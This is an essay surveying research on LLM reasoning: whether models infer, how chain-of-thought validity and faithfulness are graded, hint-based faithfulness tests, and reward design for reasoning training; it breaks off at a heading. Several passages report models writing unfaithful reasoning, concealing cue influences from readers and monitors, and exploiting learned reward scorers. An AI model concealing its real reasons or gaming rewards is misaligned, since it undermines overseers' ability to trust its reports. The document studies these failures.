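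In *How LLMs Might Think*, Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) respond to the philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang, who argue that language models don't think. Stoljar and Zhang's argument is that if models did think, they would be rational, meaning that most of their inferences would be correct, and yet they would also not be rational. Gottlieb and colleagues reject the claim that models would be rational if they thought, because a bad inference is still an inference. One theory they discuss counts a mental transition as an inference if a formal rule built into the system produces it, and that rule could be a fallacy such as affirming the consequent. Wrong answers on logic tests therefore don't show that models make no inferences.

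In their view, if models think at all, they probably only associate one thing with another. They propose a test based on what can change a transition between mental states. Someone who got sick after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, may feel ill at its smell for years. Learning that the fish had been poisoned doesn't help, because the link between the smell and the nausea doesn't respond to reasons. It weakens only through repeated harmless exposure or pairing the smell with something pleasant.

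Gottlieb and colleagues argue that training changes models in just these ways. If a model has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously", further training on text where the words rarely occur together will weaken the link, as harmless exposure does. Low ratings from people will stop it from calling questions stupid, much as an unpleasant experience would. Changing the randomness of its output doesn't target any particular transition. They consider chatting with a model the hardest case, but conclude that it isn't a rational intervention either.

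Their argument depends heavily on that last claim, and the evidence on it is mixed. A request for strict formal logic raised the ordinary Qwen3 model's formalist bias from −0.27 to 0.95 without retraining, which looks unlike curing an aversion to fish. But the request only told the model which task to do, and gave it no reason to doubt a particular conclusion. A better test would be to let a model infer that the server is down, then tell it about the loose network cable. If it withdrew the conclusion, but kept it when told something irrelevant, it would be responding to reasons in a way that the person with the lutefisk can't.

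Researchers can also look inside the models. Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that transformers, the type of network behind language models, do not bind values to variables, an operation that many theories of inference require. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to trace chains of assignments in simple programs, such as b = a followed by c = b. Researchers altered its internal activity and found that it used the same general procedure whichever variables were involved. But it was trained on such programs alone, so it may not be typical of models that learn from ordinary text.

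For those models, Millière and Buckner cite work on syllogisms by G. Kim and colleagues, who found a mechanism that works regardless of what the sentences are about. When logic and belief conflict, knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override that mechanism. This would explain why Dasgupta and Lampinen's models did worse with unbelievable conclusions, and would mean that formal rules and associations both contributed to the models' answers. But Kim and colleagues studied only base models, so the objection from Chan and colleagues applies too.

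## 2023 to 2026: judging a written chain of thought

Language models write text that people can judge, whether or not the models infer anything. People who call that text "good reasoning" may mean that its steps are valid or that it is faithful, and a chain of thought can have either quality without the other.

Frege's arguments against psychologism apply to validity, which depends on what the statements say and not on what produced them. Faithfulness, however, is an empirical question about whether the steps in a chain of thought produced the answer, as they appear to have done. To find out, researchers have to look inside the model or change something and observe the effect.

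Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what researchers saw inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, when it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. That method is valid, but it isn't the one the model had used. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the written steps were faithful, because the model's internal activity included finding the square root of 64.

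A third problem required the model to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate. The prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. The cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians, so the step was false as well as unfaithful.

Cases of invalid but faithful text are harder to establish. The nearest example is in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, where Jia and Mu (2026) cut off a model's chain of thought partway, replaced the last step with a false one, and made the model continue. Sometimes the model followed the false step to a wrong answer. In those cases the answer depended on the text, but Jia and Mu point out that the text still may not describe the model's internal computation.

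| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The model finds √0.64 by way of √64, as it writes | The model adds 36 and 59 by parallel pathways but describes carrying the 1 |
| Invalid | The model adopts a false step and follows it to a wrong answer | The model writes 0.8 as a cosine because the suggested answer requires it |

### Grading the steps

A step grader may be a human expert, a language model with written instructions, or a model that developers have trained on labelled steps. It receives the question and the solution, divided into steps, and either judges every step or names the first wrong one. Suppose the question is the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm:

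1. The perimeter is the sum of the three sides.
2. The square of the longest side is 5² + 12² = 169.
3. So the longest side is 16 cm.
4. So the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 16 = 33 cm.

The third step is wrong, because the square root of 169 is 13. The fourth follows from the earlier steps, so it is valid under the strict definition, but it relies on a false premise. Grading rules for such steps differ. *LeanPRM* (2026) instructs graders to mark everything after the first error as incorrect, while the default score of another benchmark, PRMBench, marks only the steps that are themselves wrong. The score for step 4 can therefore depend on the grading rule, even when the assessment of the mathematics is the same.

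The judgment of a whole response also depends on how the judgments of its steps are combined. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark built from leading models' answers to difficult and mostly open-ended mathematics questions, counts a response as incorrect if any step is incorrect. A long solution therefore has more chances to fail than a short one, much as uncertainties add up in Field's bound.

Models are fairly good at judging the steps of a proof but far from reliable. In *LeanPRM*, four commercial models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, labelled every step correctly in 71.7% to 80.3% of proofs.

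Experts also disagree about where an argument goes wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) compared physicists' labels with labels from a structured debate between two language models. The two sets agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both sets marked a first error, it was at the same step only 51.4% of the time. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because an argument can go wrong gradually and it can be unclear whether a false remark made while exploring an idea counts as an error.

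### Right answers with flawed steps

Yeadon and colleagues labelled 237 solutions that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote for 79 hard physics questions. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 contained errors in the reasoning.

Most of these errors did little harm. Eight were in a line of thought that the model abandoned or repaired, seven were in side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that didn't affect what the question asked for. Only two solutions, 1.3% of those with correct answers, lacked a valid argument for their conclusion. In one of them, the model had to count how many of certain numbers are below 14. It claimed that two of the numbers were exactly equal, when they are about 11.79 and 11.85, but its count was right because both are below 14.

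Yeadon and colleagues present these two cases as illustrations, not as evidence of how common such failures are. The set may contain more, because the people and models that labelled the solutions knew the correct answers and could have overlooked subtle errors in solutions that reached them. Still, the result is far from the 51.8% of correct answers with invalid reasoning that Lee and Hockenmaier cite for olympiad problems, although the two figures come from different models, subjects and definitions of an error.

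Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, sorted such errors by hand in the output of a small model trained on outcome rewards:

| How a flawed solution reached a right answer | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| It skipped a check that would have succeeded | Dividing by x without ruling out x = 0, when x is 2 | 34 |
| It relied on a numerical coincidence | Reducing 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes | 22 |
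| It generalised from a few cases | Testing n = 1, 2 and 3 and concluding that n² + n is always even | 21 |
| It jumped to the right result ("miracle step") | Writing x = 1003 after several confused lines | 21 |
| It made an assumption that happened to hold | Treating a triangle as equilateral when the largest one is | 18 |
| It made an error that the question cancelled | Finding x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for \|x\| | 15 |

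Crossing out the sixes is a bad method that would give wrong answers almost everywhere else, while dividing by x is a legitimate move with a line left out. A tally that counts both as flawed reasoning is a poor guide to how much to trust the model on the next problem.

Stronger models make such errors too. Mang and colleagues gave several of them 32 questions that the small model had only ever answered correctly through unsound reasoning. GPT-5 used flawed reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers, and o4-mini in 12 of 25. The researchers chose these questions because they were easy to get right with bad reasoning, so the rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

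An automatic grader can also exaggerate the problem. In *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering questions, a domain expert checked 15 errors that a grading model had reported inside correct answers and found that only 7 were real. The grader may also have missed other errors.

### Graders that look at the answer

Yeadon and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether seeing the correct answer helps graders check the argument or only its conclusion. They had eight language models grade the physics solutions with and without the correct answer. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of flawed solutions a grader flags and the share of sound ones it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. One model caught nearly every error, but it flagged 94.5% of all solutions, so its balanced accuracy was only 0.525.

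Seeing the correct answer raised the average from 0.637 to 0.796. But the graders caught more errors only in solutions with wrong answers, where a grader can tell that something went wrong just by comparing the final answer with the correct one. They caught slightly fewer in the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, a drop that could be due to chance.

The researchers then gave seven of the graders solutions with wrong answers and presented each wrong answer as known to be correct. The share of solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they had the true answer. Claude Fable 5, the best grader without an answer, flagged 83% of these solutions when it had no answer and 19% when it had the false one. The graders also passed the solution in 55% of the cases where they had previously found the exact first error.

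The students in Evans and colleagues' experiments did something similar when they accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge a defence of the graders that does not apply to the students. If an answer is certain to be right, an error in the reasoning is less likely, and a grader may take that into account. The students had been told to judge only whether the conclusion followed. But a grader that reasons this way is estimating whether the argument is probably sound, so researchers who want to know whether it can follow an argument have to withhold the answer. The answer key can also be wrong. Of 99 questions that the team reviewed closely, 16 had a reference answer that was incorrect or made no physical sense.

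### How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant avoids these problems because its check doesn't depend on whether the conclusion seems true. In Lean, a proof of "if the server is down, the page fails" is a function that turns any proof that the server is down into a proof that the page fails. Given this function and a proof that the server is down, Lean's kernel applies the function and obtains a proof that the page fails, which is modus ponens. The engineer has the function and a proof that the page fails. If she tries to apply the function to that proof, the kernel rejects it because the function accepts only proofs that the server is down.

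Long proofs work the same way. Each statement has a type, each proposed proof is an expression, and the kernel computes whether the expression has the type the statement requires. People or programs can find the expression by any method, including trial and error or a language model's guesses, because the kernel checks the finished expression. If an author leaves a gap, Lean requires a placeholder there and warns that the proof is incomplete.

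The kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If the engineer writes "the server is down if and only if the page fails", Lean will correctly accept her argument, even though a loose cable could also make the page fail. A library's definitions can cause subtler mistakes. Subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0, which can make a theorem about differences false or much easier to prove than intended. If an author accidentally makes contradictory assumptions, the kernel will accept a proof of any conclusion.

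No formal check can fully rule out such mistakes, because it would have to compare the formal statement with a problem written in ordinary language. Authors can reduce the risk by proving simple consequences of their definitions, for instance that a formal definition of perimeter gives 30 cm for the triangle above. Readers then need to check only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

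A Lean proof also certifies the theorem but not any English argument that comes with it, so a model might write a correct formal proof and a muddled explanation. *LeanPRM* tries to connect the two by grading proofs in ordinary language against a benchmark that includes formal proofs and labels for each step.

### Missing steps and pointless ones

Under the strict definition of validity, an argument that leaves out a premise it needs is invalid as written. For example, "The shorter sides are 5 and 12, so the longest is 13" is invalid because it doesn't state that the triangle has a right angle and that Pythagoras's theorem applies. Few readers would object to the omission, since written arguments nearly always leave something out and a proof that spelled out everything would be very tedious.

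Evaluators differ on how much omission to allow, so the same solution can pass one evaluation and fail another. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an unproved but plausible claim as an error unless it is false. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists skipped steps as a flaw in its instructions for a grading model, along with random guessing and arithmetic errors. A reasonable test is whether the author or model can supply the missing step on request. This test is imperfect for a model, because it may construct the justification only after being asked.

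Adding irrelevant steps never makes a valid argument invalid, because entailment is monotonic. If a model writes that 13 is prime in the middle of the triangle problem, its conclusion follows just as well. *MAMath-Bench* (2026), a set of mathematics problems for testing AI in education, still treats redundant and repeated steps as flaws, along with wrong, missing and swapped ones. A teacher would agree, because pupils have to find the argument among the clutter. An unnecessary step can therefore make an explanation worse without making the argument invalid, and a single score for "reasoning quality" doesn't show whether the logic or the explanation is at fault.

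It can be hard to tell from the text which steps are idle. The remark about 13 isn't needed for the logic, but it might still affect what the model writes next. A step that the logic needs might have no effect because the model already had the answer.

### What faithfulness requires

People often rely on chains of thought as a record of how models reach their answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify 1,000 papers about chains of thought and estimated that 21.7% depended on such text for a central claim. Developers and researchers also read chains of thought to oversee AI systems.

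In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg illustrate the difference between faithfulness and plausibility with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. If the model's explanation is convincing but doesn't describe how it made the prediction, the judge may rely on that explanation when deciding about the defendant's liberty. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings can't measure faithfulness, because a rater who doesn't know how the model works can judge only whether the explanation sounds right.

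They also judge faithfulness by degree, asking how faithful an explanation is for a given task or kind of input and whether that is enough for its purpose. They reject a yes-or-no standard because any readable explanation leaves out most of what happens in a large network, so a critic can always find a case where the explanation doesn't match what the network did.

Barez and colleagues propose four conditions for a written chain of thought. The steps should make a difference to the answer, the answer should depend on them, the text should include every critical cause, and the steps should meet the right standard of correctness. The last condition doesn't belong with the others, because anyone trying to correct a model that reasons badly would want an accurate account of the bad inference. Barez and colleagues concede that this condition isn't strictly necessary, since a model can reason badly,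 but they also call the four jointly necessary.

An error in the text can still be a clue that something else produced the answer. Barez and colleagues describe solutions in which a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses 13 in the next addition without comment. The correct value must have come from somewhere other than the written calculation. To find the source of miracle steps, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 likeliest answers. The correct answer was among them for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. This suggests that the model sometimes remembers an answer and attaches it to a failed derivation. But memory can't be the whole difference between the two groups, because the correct answer also appeared for most of the problems with other flaws.

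### Tests with hints

In the best-known tests of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint in the prompt that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models tended to choose the option in that position, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the pattern never appeared in the explanations, which instead gave reasons for whichever option the model had chosen.

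In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, such as a suggested answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with publicly available weights and found higher rates of acknowledgment, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an answer someone had suggested, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. But these figures depend on how acknowledgments are classified. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. A keyword-based comparison found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised.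 A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and leave more out.

The rate also depends on the hint. Young cites a study in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones, so it makes little sense to call a model "39% faithful" without specifying the type of hint.

Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies …*, used a stricter criterion. A chain of thought can mention a user's politics in passing and then produce an answer that suits them without ever stating a decision to do so. Gema and colleagues count only an explicit statement of that decision. They combine two rates:

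unreported adoption = share of answers that follow the cue × (1 − share of those whose text states the decision)

If a model follows the cue in half of its answers and states the decision in 40% of those, the other 60% leave it unstated, which is 30% of all its answers (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

The researchers tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. They varied whether the user's preference was stated in a plain summary or had to be inferred from material such as emails, and whether it arrived in the user's message or through a tool such as a search of the user's files. All 15 models reported the decision less often when the preference was implicit, and less often when it came through a tool. That second drop ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The models also adopted the preference without reporting it more often when it came through a tool,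 and telling them that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference in unreported adoption by at most 7 points.

Each question had cues for two opposing sides, and the answers followed the cue in only 43% to 58% of cases. Gema and colleagues left out questions on which the model took a firm position without a cue, but some of the remaining answers may still have matched the cue by coincidence. This is a weakness in the design, because in those cases there was no influence to report in the text.

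Hint tests detect one kind of unfaithfulness, the omission of a cause that the researchers planted. They can overstate it, because a hint might lead a model to consider option C first and the model might then choose it because of the argument it writes. The text would omit the start of the process but describe the rest correctly. Hint tests can also miss unfaithfulness, since a model that mentions the hint may still misdescribe everything else it did.

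Models also write unfaithful reasoning when no hint has been planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a study in which models answered "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and gave reasoning for each answer. At most one of those arguments can be sound. A tendency to say "Yes" would explain both answers, but it appears in neither argument.

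### Changing or resampling the steps

Another kind of test alters the reasoning itself. Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly and inserted a false step into its reasoning. The model might ignore the step, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B, the small model they studied most, followed the false step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on primary-school mathematics, 22.3% on exam questions about many subjects and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks.

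Those figures differ partly because the false steps were of different kinds. But when Jia and Mu altered numbers in both sets of problems, the share was 64.5% on difficult multistep arithmetic, about 16 times the share on the primary-school problems. On easy problems, the model seems able to reach the answer without relying on what it has written.

A model that ignores a false step may still be using its written reasoning, just as people who spot a wrong figure in their notes and work around it are still using their notes. Jia and Mu tried to separate responses that silently avoided the error from those that openly corrected it, but the division depended heavily on the instructions given to the model that classified them. The finding on how often errors carry through is more secure.

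Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of steps without altering them. They stopped a model's solution at each step, had the model complete it 50 times, and counted how often it reached the original answer. If V is the chance before a step and Q is the chance after it, the importance of the step is

A = Q − V

In one geometry solution, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the setup, and later that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two remarks look equally important, but the first didn't change the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52% to 94%, so the measure A was 0.42 for the second remark.

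Du and colleagues then asked language models to identify the important steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best possible score. Training a model for the task helped a lot with solutions that ended in wrong answers, but much less with those that ended in correct ones. So a reader may judge every step correctly and still not know which ones mattered.

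A low value of A doesn't show that a step was unnecessary, though. If a model is almost certain to write down Pythagoras's theorem next, writing it barely changes the chance of the right answer, because nearly all the completions sampled before that step would include the theorem anyway. The same applies to one of the study's broader results. With its thinking mode on, one small model was more likely than not to reach the right answer from the first step in 61% of responses, up from 24%. Du and colleagues say that such problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But each of the 50 completions included further reasoning, so the model may have solved the problem through that reasoning, which was reliable enough to usually succeed.

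Looking inside the model, as Anthropic did, comes closest to observing the process directly. But researchers needed several hours to understand the result for a few dozen words, and the method captured only part of the computation even on short prompts. If they find no trace of a calculation described in a model's chain of thought, it may still have happened in the part they couldn't see.

### People's reports of their own reasons

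Psychologists have reason to doubt that a model's explanation is more trustworthy if it resembles one a person would give. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't report what influenced them. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. From left to right, the pairs received 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of the choices. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. The models that Turpin and colleagues tested also favored one position and gave other reasons for their choice.

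Nisbett and Wilson argued that people explain their choices largely by drawing on shared ideas about what would be a sensible cause. Someone who prefers one pair of stockings will cite the knit or the weave, since those are good reasons to prefer stockings. Such explanations are sometimes right, when the real cause is also the one anyone would guess. Later psychologists have disputed how general this failure to identify real causes is, and a person who works through a long sum on paper can usually say which steps they took.

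Anthropic suggests a similar explanation for its addition example. The model learned to explain arithmetic from human-written explanations, but it had to learn to do arithmetic without any such guide. Training on human text would then make its explanations sound human whether or not they were accurate. A model's claim to have carried the 1 can therefore be unfaithful, even though the same claim would be faithful from a person who added 36 and 59 on paper.

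### Whether the process matters

Ned Block gave the classic argument in 1981 for why it matters what produced a series of steps, even if the steps are valid. He imagined a machine that replies as sensibly as a person by looking up what to type next. Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because all the intelligence in the conversation belonged to the programmers who had worked out the replies in advance.

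The machine could store chains of thought in the same way. All the proofs it printed might be valid, and a reader could learn mathematics from them, but they wouldn't be evidence that the machine could reason about a question its programmers hadn't foreseen.

One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. A table for adding every pair of 20-digit numbers would need about 10⁴⁰ entries, and there are far more sensible conversations than that. Block needed the machine only to be possible, since he was arguing about what intelligence is, but the objection has some force for real systems. A model that correctly answers many varied questions it can't have seen must be doing something more efficient than looking them up. Success on new problems is therefore evidence about the model's process, although it doesn't show that the process is the one described in the written chain of thought.

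Some researchers deny that the text has to describe anything. A language model runs through its network once for each token, so a longer output gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results. Højer cites a finding that even nonsensical chains of thought can improve performance on certain tasks. On this view, the text is more like an abacus than an argument. It asserts nothing, so calling it invalid would be a mistake, and it could be useful even if no reader could understand it.

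In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue that a process needn't resemble human reasoning to count as reasoning. Reasoning models imitate people thinking aloud and test and revise what they have written, which lets them solve problems that once required human reasoners. Kempt and Lavie conclude that this is a form of reasoning, though they think it lacks human understanding and fails in ways that people don't. This is a good argument against requiring human mechanisms, but it works less well for the nonsense text that Højer mentions, because the visible imitation of thinking can't be what solves the problem in that case.

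How to judge text also depends on its use. If it serves only as the model's working memory, the right test is whether it helps. Once the model offers it to a reader as the reason for an answer, the reader can hold it to the standards of argument. *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* (Muhammad, 2026) applies the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that giving a reason means taking on commitments that one must defend or withdraw when challenged. Muhammad questioned Claude Sonnet about a short answer it had given on banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, and presented a finding that contradicted one of the answer's premises. The model stayed coherent and discussed revising its position but didn't clearly withdraw anything.

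One answer from one model is weak evidence, but the same test works on anyone who gives reasons, including the engineer after a colleague has found the loose cable.

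## 2022 to 2026: what training for reasoning rewards

Reinforcement learning uses the score for a chain of thought to change the model, while evaluation alone leaves the model unchanged. If the score is a poor measure of reasoning, training can make the model better at exploiting the flaw. A rule that is good enough for marking a hundred solutions may therefore be unsuitable for training.

### Four rewards

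Developers can reward reasoning in four main ways, and each enforces a different standard:

| Reward | Formula | Standard | What can earn it undeservedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | R = 1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0 | A true conclusion | A lucky guess |
| Process | R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, or the smallest of the pₜ | Steps that a scorer rates as correct | A bad step that the scorer misses |
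| Proof assistant | R = 1 if it accepts the proof, otherwise 0 | Entailment from axioms and definitions | A proof of a misstated theorem |
| Human preference | P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) | Approval by the people who compare answers | A convincing fallacy |

Outcome reward requires only an answer key for mathematics or a set of tests for code. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trains models with it. The model writes a group of solutions to the same question, 16 in DeepSeek's case, and each solution gets

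advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a group contains a valid derivation of the right answer, a lucky guess at it and two wrong answers. Their outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the derivation and the guess each have an advantage of 1 and training reinforces them equally. If the reward also required a valid derivation, the rewards would be 1, 0, 0 and 0. The derivation's advantage would rise to 1.73, and the guess's would fall to −0.58, the same as for the wrong answers.

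A process reward needs a score for every step, usually from a second model called a process reward model (PRM). In the notation of *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), the score of step t is

pₜ = PRM([q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁], xₜ)

which is the estimated probability that step xₜ is correct, given the question q and the earlier steps. Ten steps that each score 0.95 give 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 by the product and 0.95 by the minimum. The choice can change which solution wins. Three steps at 0.85 give 0.61 by the product, slightly more than the ten steps, but only 0.85 by the minimum. The product treats the chances of error as independent, and it penalises length. Field's bound, which allows for the worst case, would go down to 0.50 for the ten steps.

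Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) tested both rules at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Their scorer picked the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 mathematics problems. Its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, so the choice of rule made little difference in that test. To train the scorer, people had labelled about 800,000 steps, under instructions that a good step must be reasonable, appropriate and easy to verify as well as correct. A valid step with a hard-to-verify calculation would therefore count as bad. This standard is closer to what careful readers would endorse on reflection than to entailment.

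A scorer trained on examples can also make systematic errors. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on the scorer's output can exploit those errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts learned scores with steps that a program has "checked rather than predicted", and proposes automatic checks based on the data type that each basic operation declares. Such a check can confirm that a step returned a number, but perhaps not that the number is correct.

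Of the four rewards, only acceptance by a proof assistant directly enforces entailment. Developers still have to fix the theorem in advance and withhold the reward from proofs with placeholders or added axioms, or the model could learn to prove something easier. The reward is also unavailable for most everyday questions, such as what is wrong with the engineer's page, because they have no formal statement.

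In preference training, people choose the better answer in each pair of answers, and a reward model learns a score r for each answer by fitting the Bradley–Terry model (last row of the table) to those choices. Suppose 70% of readers prefer the engineer's confident "the server is down" to a more careful explanation that mentions the cable. The reward model will learn to score the confident answer about 0.85 higher, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.85) ≈ 0.70. The formula uses only which answer readers chose, not why. The score may track validity fairly well if the readers are logicians with plenty of time, but it will track plausibility if they are in a hurry.

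### Two policies

A policy is a model's current way of responding. Policy A might answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, all by valid derivations, while policy B answers 80 correctly, 40 by valid derivations and 40 by guesses, remembered answers or errors that cancel out.

Under outcome reward, A averages 0.70 and B averages 0.80, so training favours B. If the reward also requires a valid derivation, A still averages 0.70 but B drops to 0.40. Developers can also combine the two by giving 1 for a right answer and a bonus w if its derivation is valid. A then averages 0.70 + 0.70w and B averages 0.80 + 0.40w, so A does better when w exceeds 1/3.

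This assumes a perfect check of validity. If the checker passes every valid derivation but also a share f of B's invalid ones, B averages 0.40 + 0.40f and overtakes A once f exceeds 0.75. Few developers would start with such a bad checker, but f can rise during training even if the checker stays the same, because training reinforces the invalid derivations that pass.

B can be the better policy for someone who needs only the answers to questions of the same kind, because it gets ten more right. The advantage may not last on unfamiliar questions. If B's invalid methods worked half as often there, while valid derivations worked as well as before, B would get 60 right and A would still get 70.

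### Final answers and labelled steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind made the first broad comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They trained a model with 70 billion weights on primary-school math problems. The model got 23.5% of the answers wrong when trained with only final answers as feedback, and a similar 22.3% when trained to imitate human-written solutions.

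The models differed more in their reasoning. Human raters checked 200 solutions with correct answers from each model for mistakes. They found mistakes in 12.4% of solutions from the best model trained directly on final answers without human solutions, compared with 3.8% from a model trained on feedback about each step. These figures are uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 22.8% if one rater is enough.

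Training before the reward stage also mattered. A model that first imitated human solutions and then trained on final answers had an error rate of 3.7%. It seems to have learned habits of valid reasoning from those solutions, and outcome reward did not remove them.

Lightman and colleagues found a larger benefit from step labels in 2023. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, a scorer trained on steps picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for one trained on outcomes. They used the scorers only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them, and they judged the choices by their final answers. Their result shows that checking steps helps to find right answers, but it doesn't show that rewarding steps makes reasoning valid.

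Outcome feedback can sometimes teach a model to check steps. Uesato and colleagues found that scorers trained only on whether final answers were right agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the labels they had been trained on. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar effect to train models. A model reads a solution, thinks in writing and judges whether the solution is right. The reward depends only on whether that verdict is correct. Thinking that correctly assesses the steps is more likely to lead to the right verdict, so training strengthens it. This argument holds only if the validity of the steps determines the outcome and the model needs its written thoughts to predict it. The first condition fails when a flawed solution reaches the right answer by luck, and a model that checked the steps properly could then lose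 its reward for finding the flaw.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the cost of readable reasoning

Guo and colleagues trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero without the usual stage of imitating worked examples. They hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would explore. They added together two rewards, one for a right answer or code that passed its tests and one for putting the reasoning between the required markers, and neither depended on how the model reasoned.

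On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common of several answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7%. The model's solutions also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. At one point, its use of the word "wait" suddenly increased.

These results show that developers can leave out the demonstrations. They are weaker evidence that demonstrations would have held the model back, because R1-Zero's base model had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and people also stop to say "wait" and reconsider.

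R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. Switching languages doesn't make an argument invalid, so a reward for right answers gave the model no reason to stop. For the final model, DeepSeek-R1, the team started again from the base model with thousands of examples of conversational, human-like reasoning. They also added a reward for consistency:

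language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

This reward is the share of words in the right language, so it is 0.9 if 900 of 1,000 words are. Using the reward slightly reduced the model's performance, but the team kept it because people prefer text they can read, not because it made the reasoning more logical.

Scores from different stages give some idea of what the human-like examples did:

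| Test | R1-Zero | After human-like examples | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 78.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (how often a judge prefers the model's answers) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 87.6 |

The drop in mathematics scores in the middle column fits the hypothesis that human reasoning patterns limit models. Guo and colleagues attribute the drop to the small number of examples, and further reinforcement learning made up the loss on AIME but not on the Chinese olympiad. A direct test of the hypothesis would compare two models trained in the same way except for the examples, but the stages of R1 differ in too many other ways.

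The team did not use learned scorers for reasoning, whether they scored outcomes or steps, because models had exploited them during large-scale training. They used preference rewards only for general requests and limited them to the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use also led to exploitation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that the stages were ordered this way because reasoning skills are fragile, and rule-based rewards had to establish them before preference rewards became feasible.

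DeepSeek-V3 generated the preferences by comparing each pair of answers four times, in random order, and the team kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The resulting helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning behind it. Rewarding how a chain of thought looks can make it less faithful, because a model can learn to write reasoning that scores well while reaching its answers some other way. DeepSeek's safety reward, however, covered the whole response, including the reasoning.

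### Rewarding rigorous proofs

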